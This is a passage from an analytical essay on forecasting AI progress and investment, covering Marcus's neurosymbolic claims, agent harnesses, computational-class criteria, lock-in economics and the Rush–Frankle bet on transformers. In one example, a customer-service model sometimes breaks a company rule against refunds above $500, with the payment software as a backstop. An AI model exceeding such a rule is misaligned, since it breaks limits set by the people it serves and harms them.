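The reply is that Marcus had predicted AI would need something more radical. In the same essay he wrote that neurosymbolic methods would not solve every problem and that AI would also need a large store of knowledge and a way to build models of the world from text and video. He said that generative AI had reached a plateau and would "soon flame out". In 2026 he still expected the remaining breakthroughs to take at least a decade. According to Infobae, he calls the additions to today's models "patches" and says the field has to start over from scratch.

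These statements are consistent if Claude Code is a small step in the direction he recommended. But then its success confirms only his modest claim, that a language model works better with other software checking it. It doesn't confirm his broader claim that AI needs a new foundation, which becomes less plausible if patched language models keep improving.

It also matters which part of the system supplies the intelligence. In the expert systems of the 1980s, rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In Claude Code, most of that knowledge is in the network, and the rules manage permissions, tools and memory. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. He said that apart from the visual interface, most of what remains handles security, permissions and automatic checks. We would not expect developers to keep cutting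 back the symbolic part if it supplied the intelligence.

Not all of Marcus's opponents had rejected this type of system either. Marcus quotes Yann LeCun as doubting neurosymbolic AI because logical reasoning is discrete, whereas networks learn by gradual adjustment. That objection applies to training logic and a network together. Developers write a harness by hand, so its success doesn't show that LeCun was wrong.

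Astra's notes make "neurosymbolic" even harder to define. While playing, it invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of moves. These are symbols with rules for combining them, but a neural network wrote and interpreted them. If they make Astra neurosymbolic, then any model whose chain of thought contains algebra is neurosymbolic too, and Marcus's forecast that AI would need symbols can hardly fail. If they don't, Astra did something he thought would require a hybrid. Marcus could make the forecast testable by claiming that models need symbolic parts written by people, and naming a task that models fail when those parts are removed.

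### Three criteria for sameness

A forecaster could put two systems in the same class if they have the same network design, if they have the same computational class (the set of problems the whole system could solve as inputs get longer), or if the stated cause of failure still operates. The table applies these criteria to four changes, starting from a transformer that answers in a single pass.

| Change | Same network design? | Same computational class? | Does the stated mechanism still operate? |
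|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes | No | Too few sequential steps: no. Errors that compound: yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Imitation of text: only in part |
| Code tools | Yes | No | The network may still lack the algorithm, but the answer no longer depends on it |
| State-space layers mixed with attention | No | Usually | Usually |

Chain of thought doesn't change the network, but theorists have proved that it greatly enlarges the set of problems the network can solve. The seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested describe a single pass through the network, so a reasoning model's success doesn't refute them. LeCun's argument about compounding errors does apply to reasoning models, since they still write one token at a time.

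Reinforcement learning changes only the weights, so it can't move a network out of its computational class. It can still remove a failure that came from imitating text, such as guessing an answer that a human writer would have known. Developers often combine it with chain of thought, as in o1, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The two structural criteria give different answers on whether adding a code tool changes the architecture. By network design, GPT-4 answering at once and GPT-4 running Python are the same system. By computational class they differ, but the model with Python is in much the same class as an idealized model with a very long chain of thought, which could in theory carry out the same program step by step. Computational class doesn't account for the interpreter's greater speed and reliability, which matter a great deal to Marcus and Chollet.

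Code tools also bring systems closer to the hybrid Chollet described in 2024. A small language model that plays by writing and running Python won a mid-2026 ARC-AGI-3 prize (ARC Prize, 2026). In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra wrote its own search programs and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. These programs can be tested against reality, which Chollet had said was not true of o3's. But he had expected a search program that calls a network, whereas here the network controls when to write and run a search program.

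A state-space layer reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, whereas attention can look back at every earlier token. Several companies have built models that mix the two. These hybrids are not pure transformers in design, so a critic of transformers could dismiss their successes. But developers train them on the same text and for the same objective as transformers, and the usual state-space layers have similar limits to transformers in a single pass, although some variants escape them. If a hybrid doesn't hallucinate, a critic who blames hallucination on next-word prediction should therefore count that as a failed prediction.

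Whether Kambhampati's forecast failed also depends on the criterion. He spoke of models that generate one token after another, as o1 does, so by his wording the forecast failed. By computational class, o1 is a different system and the forecast remains untested. The mechanism he proposed, that models retrieve familiar plans, seems weaker in o1-preview but still present, since disguising the words still lowered its score.

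The stated mechanism is the best of the three criteria because it comes from the forecaster's own reasons, but it is easy to abuse. Chollet inferred from low ARC scores that language models couldn't build new programs, and from o3's high score that o3 could. If a high score always shows that the mechanism has gone, no ARC score can count against the theory. He needed evidence of the mechanism from outside ARC, and his cipher example provides it. A model that fetches stored programs should do much worse on rare shifts than on common ones, but McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did about equally well on rare and common versions of their original tasks. That supports Chollet's view that something had changed, though the later confusion with Breakout suggests that the change was incomplete.

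A forecaster who has no such sign should use the class as originally worded, even if the result is embarrassing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now separates base models that answer in a single shot, reasoning systems, and entries built for its competitions. If Chollet had limited his doubts to single-shot models in June 2024, o3 would not have counted against him, but readers would have learned less about what was coming.

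### The model and the product

Changing what a model can compute in a single pass requires changing the network, which may take months, but a company can change the harness in days. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the published games with two settings and no new training. A forecast about the model alone may therefore stay true while the product does what the forecast seemed to rule out. GPT-5 failed most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks with reasoning off but solved most of them with it on, and few people who need a correct answer would leave it off.

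Infobae gives the example of a company that tells its customer-service model never to refund more than $500. A forecast that the model will sometimes break this rule is probably right. But if the program that makes the payments refuses anything above $500, customers will never receive more, however often the model breaks the rule. The forecast is then wrong about what the system will do, but it is still useful to the engineer because it shows where to put the limit.

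Forecasts about a model alone are most accurate for products that add little to the model. A voice assistant may have no time for a long chain of thought, and a program on a phone may have too little computing power for one. Some tasks have no test or database to catch mistakes. In these cases the model's errors reach the user.

The boundary can also move after the forecast. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to enter models the same way. Someone forecasting products therefore needs one forecast for the model in a fixed, minimal harness and another for the best system that uses only general-purpose tools. For Astra, the two forecasts would have differed by 37 percentage points on the day ARC Prize published its scores.

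## Can anyone forecast when investment will move to another architecture?

Marcus was certain that the AI industry would turn away from its focus on large language models, but he told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". When he reviewed his forecasts for 2024, he judged that he had been largely right about the technical and economic limits of generative AI but "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it got one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

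He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose to $500 billion in October 2025 and to $852 billion by March 2026. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

People who know what a technology can't do apparently still can't predict when investors will leave it. In the cases below, forecasts of no change within a year or two were usually right, but nobody predicted the year of a shift.

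### What has to happen before money moves

Marcus described to Hoffmann how a technical limit might lead investment to shift: hallucinations restrict what AI companies can sell, enough people notice, and investors' mood changes. He attributed the delay in this shift to crowd psychology and said that venture capitalists only wanted LLMs, which left "no oxygen" for anything else.

Each step in this account could fail even if the limit is real. Customers may accept the fault or pay people to check for it. There may be no rival to invest in, or the existing technology may improve faster than the rival does. Suppose a critic is 95% sure that a limit is real. Given that, she sees a 50% chance that it will hurt revenue within three years, then a 30% chance that a better rival will be ready, and then a 50% chance that investors will switch to it. The chance that all this happens is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3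 × 0.5, or about 7%. If she became completely certain of the limit, the figure would rise by less than half a percentage point. (Money could also move without any limit, if a rival turned out to be much cheaper.)

Investors also have to guess what other investors will do. Suppose testing a new architecture at full scale costs $10 billion, and ten investors could each put in $1 billion. If all ten join, each gets back $2 billion on average. If anyone stays out, the project runs out of money and the others lose their stakes. An investor should join only if there is at least a 50% chance that the other nine will. If each of the others is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the investor should stay out. All ten might therefore believe in the architecture and still not fund it. A small change in their confidence in each other could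 also release the $10 billion all at once, which makes the date of investment hard to predict.

A crash is a different event from a shift, because investors who lose faith in LLMs may leave AI altogether. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set out terms for a crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus.) A crash would require at least two of the following:

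- annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026
- annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in 2025 or 2026
- data-center revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia in any quarter before the bet ends

Remmelt would win $25,000 if the market crashed and lose $5,000 if it didn't, so he needed the chance of a crash to be at least one in six to break even. In a later comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he lowered his estimate to about one in eight because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-center revenue had reached $89 billion in one quarter, more than ten times the threshold. OpenAI's revenue is also far above its threshold, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost.

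Gary Marcus has been careful not to give a date. *Govern or Be Governed*, Zuckerman's notes on a conference talk from October 2025, records Marcus's view that at some point someone will refuse to write another check. Asked when the bubble would burst, Marcus replied that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent, and suggested that individuals shouldn't bet against AI stocks.

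### Engineers who left the propeller early

Engineers sometimes abandon a technology before it fails. The historian Edward Constant called the reason a "presumptive anomaly". *Cold numbers* (2019), a paper on superconducting computers, quotes him: "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist". Engineers may presume one because science implies that the current system will fail under future conditions, or that a radically different system would do much better.

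Constant's main example was the turbojet. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft while also moving in a circle. If the aircraft flies at 200 meters per second and the tip circles at 275, the tip travels through the air at √(200² + 275²), or about 340 meters per second, roughly the speed of sound near the ground. Shock waves then form and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power. Propeller aircraft were still improving quickly when some engineers began work on jets, and *Cold numbers* describes the background to the turbojet as remarkably successful.

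Engineers could use this forecast because it gave a speed at which the trouble would begin, and air forces wanted to fly that fast. Even so, funding came slowly. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry wasn't interested, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. A small group of private investors backed him in 1936, but the ministry didn't order an engine for flight until 1939, when war was close. The approach of war had a lot to do with when the government paid for an alternative to the propeller.

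Investors also couldn't tell from the propeller's limit which alternative to buy. According to *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010), engineers got around the limit with turboprops, rockets, jets and turbofans, and the turbofan eventually became the basis of a new generation of aircraft. A turboprop still has a propeller, driven by a turbine instead of pistons. Someone who bet against propellers in 1930 would have been right about fast aircraft, but airlines still fly turboprops on short routes.

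For language models, the theorems about a single pass come closest to a presumptive anomaly. But they don't establish how long an input must be before a model of practical size fails, and most customers don't need a model to answer in a single pass.

A rival can also delay its own success by provoking a response. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, study the deliberate improvement of an old technology after a new one appears, as when builders of sailing ships faced competition from steam. Investors who wait for the old technology to stop improving may therefore wait longer because a good alternative exists. (Optical lithography is a similar case.)

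### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because users gain experience and suppliers make better tools. The economist Brian Arthur showed that this can make it impossible to predict which competing technology will win, even for someone who knows everyone's preferences. In the model in his 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time and choose whichever of two technologies is worth more to them at that moment.

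Suppose the buyers are laboratories choosing between architectures A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 7.5, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 7.5. Each adoption of an architecture adds 1 to its value for every later buyer. At first, each laboratory chooses its favorite. But once A is three adoptions ahead, a laboratory that prefers B gains 3 from A's lead and gives up only 2.5, so it chooses A. Each further adoption widens A's lead, so every later laboratory chooses A too.

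If the laboratories arrive in random order, each architecture has an even chance of winning. On average, one of them wins after nine adoptions, and in a quarter of cases one wins after the first three. Without knowing the order of arrival, an observer who knows every number in the example can predict that one architecture will take the whole market, but not which one.

Stronger preferences change the odds. If k_A is the lead that A needs to win over B's supporters, and k_B is the lead that B needs to win over A's supporters, then

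P(A wins) = k_B ÷ (k_A + k_B)

If A's supporters valued it 5.5 above B, they would hold out until B was six ahead. A's chance would then be 6 ÷ (3 + 6), or two thirds.

The better technology does not always win. Suppose each adoption of B would have added 2 to its value instead of 1, but the first three laboratories all happened to prefer A. After 100 adoptions of A, a laboratory that prefers B values A at 107.5 and B at only 10. It chooses A, although B would have been worth 210 to it if B had been adopted 100 times instead. A government or investor would have to pay this laboratory more than 97.5 to make it choose B.

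The buyers in Arthur's example can't wait and never switch, but an AI company trains new models often and can try a different design each time, so lock-in is weaker in AI than in his example. His buyers also ignore what others will do later. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that rational expectations about other people's future choices can make lock-in worse, as in the example with ten investors.

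Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. Transformers might therefore lose part of the market once better tools and more experienced engineers no longer add much. Marcus's claim about diminishing returns is about the gain from training on more data, not the benefits of adoption. A company could find that more data no longer helps and still keep the transformer because its software and chips suit that architecture.

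### Chips that favor one design

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, applied a similar idea to computing in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. Neural networks lost for decades because suitable chips arrived long after researchers had learned how to train networks with several layers. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. Hooker recounts that a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors (GPUs), chips that companies had developed for video games.

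GPUs do many calculations at once, so they suit transformers, which process all the positions in a text together. In *Podcast episode* (2022), Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, told Chris Potts of Stanford University that this creates a loop. Manufacturers build chips for transformers because transformers work, and those chips make transformers more dominant and other architectures harder to explore. Rush thought this might be the fastest way to larger models in the short term but bad for research in the long term.

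Researchers can adapt the transformer's rivals to the chips too. State-space models read a text in order, which would be slow on a GPU if it had to finish each step before starting the next. Albert Gu and Tri Dao therefore designed Mamba, a state-space model released in 2023, around the way a GPU uses its memory. About six months later they redesigned it as Mamba-2 to rely more on large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do especially well. They also showed that some state-space models are mathematically a form of attention, so Mamba became more like the transformer as they adapted it to the same hardware.

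The transformer's dominance doesn't prove that the industry has made a mistake. A FindLaw article on path dependence reserves the term lock-in for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Nobody has publicly shown that another architecture beats the transformer at the scale of the leading models, and a full test could cost billions. By this standard, lock-in is unproven, because the industry may have chosen the best design so far.

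### How long funders took in the past

Important neural-network groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute were turning to other work by the mid-1960s, before Minsky and Papert published their 1969 book. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned the usual story that this book ended funding for neural networks. The US defense research agency, ARPA, had been giving large grants to symbolic AI since 1963. Researchers already knew about many of the networks' limits in the early 1960s, and Minsky and Papert's arguments circulated before the book came out.

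Olazaran argued that people came to read the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had by then gained funding and authority. On his account, the book helped to justify a move already under way. The field lost its best-known advocate when Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, died in 1971. A few researchers carried on with little money.

Funders began to return to neural networks in the late 1980s. Paul Werbos had described how to train multilayer networks with backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, but the method became popular only after 1986. By then the market for expert systems, the main commercial product of symbolic AI, was starting to struggle. DARPA, formerly ARPA, studied neural networks in 1987 and 1988 and then set up a program for them.

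The largest shift came after 2012. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used such networks to read checks. But most researchers preferred other methods until a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google bought their three-person company within six months.

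| Discovery | Known by | Large funders acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer perceptrons can't do some simple tasks | Early 1960s; full proofs in 1969 | Mid-1960s | Money began to move before the book |
| Backpropagation trains multilayer networks | 1974 | Late 1980s | About 14 years |
| Convolutional networks can learn to read images | 1989 | 2013 | 24 years |
| GPUs greatly speed up the training of large networks | 2009 | 2013 | 4 years |
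| Transformers translate better than recurrent networks | 2017 | 2019, when Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI | 2 years |

These delays vary too much for an average to be useful, and they depend on where one starts counting. The investment shift of 2013 came 24 years after the convolutional network, four years after an early demonstration of GPUs for large networks, and less than six months after the ImageNet result. Companies acted quickly once they saw a large public success. To predict the date, a forecaster in 2005 would have had to foresee a large enough collection of labeled photographs, suitable chips and a team willing to combine them.

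The table contains roughly four changes of direction in 60 years. Someone who predicted every January that nothing would change would have been right in more than 90% of those years but wrong in the years that mattered most to investors. At a rate of one change every 15 years, the chance of a change within any four years is about 24%. This estimate is very rough because historians could count the changes differently and the AI industry is now far larger.

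### Who is paying for alternatives now

Investors have begun to put large sums into other approaches. The table lists some funding rounds that companies working on these approaches announced between late 2025 and March 2026, followed by two rounds at companies that mainly develop LLMs.

| Company | Approach | Round |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun | World models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop | $1.03 billion |
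| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional spaces | $1 billion |
| Harmonic | A neural network that writes proofs, and a program that checks them | $120 million |
| Inception | Text generators that refine many tokens at once | $50 million |
| AUI | A neurosymbolic system for conversations with customers | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Mainly LLMs | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | Mainly LLMs | $30 billion |

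The two LLM companies raised nearly 70 times as much as the other five together. The list is incomplete, and large companies such as Google also pay for research on alternatives from their own budgets. But Marcus's remark to Hoffmann that venture capitalists only want LLMs is no longer literally true, since two of the other five raised about a billion dollars each.

Much of this money is still going into transformers. LeCun's approach trains a network to predict an abstract description of what is missing from a scene, instead of the next word, and the versions he published at Meta use transformers. Inception's text generators also use them. Harmonic pairs its network with an ordinary proof checker. These companies are betting more against next-word prediction, or against a network that works alone, than against the transformer itself. Someone who blames hallucination on the training objective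 can therefore count the investment in AMI Labs as a move to an alternative, but someone who blames the transformer may not be able to.

Hybrid designs have changed the network itself more, and established companies built most of them. AI21's Jamba, from 2024, uses attention in one of every eight layers and state-space layers in the rest. Some of IBM's Granite 4.0 models use attention in one of every ten layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses standard attention in one of every four. All three are language models, so their funding counts as spending on LLMs.

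Companies don't always keep such changes. In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax used a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers of its M1 model, but it returned to full attention in M2 four months later. It explained that the substitute had shown weaknesses in complex, multi-step reasoning in larger models. Small tests hadn't revealed the problem. *The Post-Transformer Era* makes a similar point about a proposed design with long-term memory, which its inventors had tested at about 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

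### The wager on 1 January 2027

Rush has a bet on the transformer's future with Jonathan Frankle, who was at Harvard when they made the bet. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the bet, Frankle's position is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027, and Rush's is that it won't.

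Rush made the bet because of S4, a state-space model that Gu and others had developed in a university laboratory with a fairly small budget. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed since 2017, and concluded that nothing important in their core structure was different. Progress had come from data, training and extensions. He wanted to believe that a small group could still come up with something radically new.

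But in October 2022 Rush told Potts that he expected to lose the bet. A company that trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, collect the computing power and build the software, so it won't risk many major changes. These pressures could hold back a better architecture even if one existed. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Potts observed that if training became cheap enough, someone could quickly try the next idea and Rush might win.

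| Forecast | Date of the figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus) | February 2025 | 90% |
| The same question | November 2025 | 98% |
| A transformer-like model leads on 1 January 2027 (Manifold) | August 2025 | 56% |
| The same question | April 2026 | 64% |
| Transformers lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028 (Manifold) | February 2026 | 16% |

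Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) had 19 forecasters when it stood at 98%, and Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had only a handful of traders. Even with so few people, the gap between 98% and 64% is too large to ignore. Manifold's traders may have been less confident about the technology, or they may have worried about what "Transformer-like" means. Someone who is sure that a hybrid will lead in January could still reasonably put the chance near 50%, because it is unclear whether a hybrid would count.

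People asked about such cases early on. One trader asked about Jamba, and another about mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The market's creator reported Rush's answer that mixtures of experts count as transformers if the experts do. When Potts raised diffusion models, which refine a rough output step by step, Rush said he would have to discuss it with Frankle, and noted that Imagen, a diffusion model that generates images, relied heavily on a transformer to read the prompt.

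The bet has less than three months left, and Frankle is the clear favorite. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google described the model as transformer-based, and no company has announced that a system without attention leads on most language tasks. The judges may still have trouble settling the bet, because AI companies rarely publish the full designs of their best models and the proposition doesn't list the benchmarks.

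Older forecasts that transformers would remain dominant have also done well. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about language modeling in December 2025, and forecasters put the probability at 94%. The answer to Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer* was no for the end of 2024. One trader sold a position against transformers in the Rush–Frankle market because he expected researchers to spend the next few years on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. He was forecasting what researchers would work on, which may be easier to predict than whether a better architecture exists.

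### A change that investors might not notice

Developers may never need to replace the transformer if they keep adding the best ideas from rival architectures to it. In mid-2023, Gwern surveyed dozens of attempts to make attention more efficient and found that each had drawbacks and none had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. Developers have since built some of those ideas into leading transformer models.

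DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, reduces the computation that attention needs for long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons in each attention head. DeepSeek trained a small component that uses little compute to pick out the 2,048 earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the full attention operation uses only those. This cuts the full attention comparisons to about 200 million. The small component still scores all the earlier tokens, so some of the original computation remains. A startup whose only advantage was cheaper processing of long texts would now find it harder to attract investors.

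Absorbing ideas from other architectures can't fix every weakness of transformers, however. More efficient attention doesn't help a model that fails because of its training objective, and state-space layers usually don't remove the limits of processing all positions in parallel. If a task needed a network that worked step by step, developers might have to give up the parallel training that made transformers successful. They have avoided this so far by letting models write out their reasoning.

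People who expect a successor to transformers may still keep paying for them. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman as telling students he would bet that another architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. His company, OpenAI, has raised more than $100 billion to build and run transformers. His bet is consistent with that spending, because OpenAI can sell what works now and switch when something better appears.

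If AI companies did switch to another architecture, investors might not move any money. They buy shares in companies, and a company can replace attention layers with something else from one model to the next without telling its shareholders. Anyone forecasting a shift in investment has to say whether such a change would count. Forecasters could ask whether the best model from each of four named companies still has attention layers, which would measure the change in architecture if the companies disclosed it. They could also ask how much money goes to companies founded to replace LLMs, but the two questions could easily have different answers.
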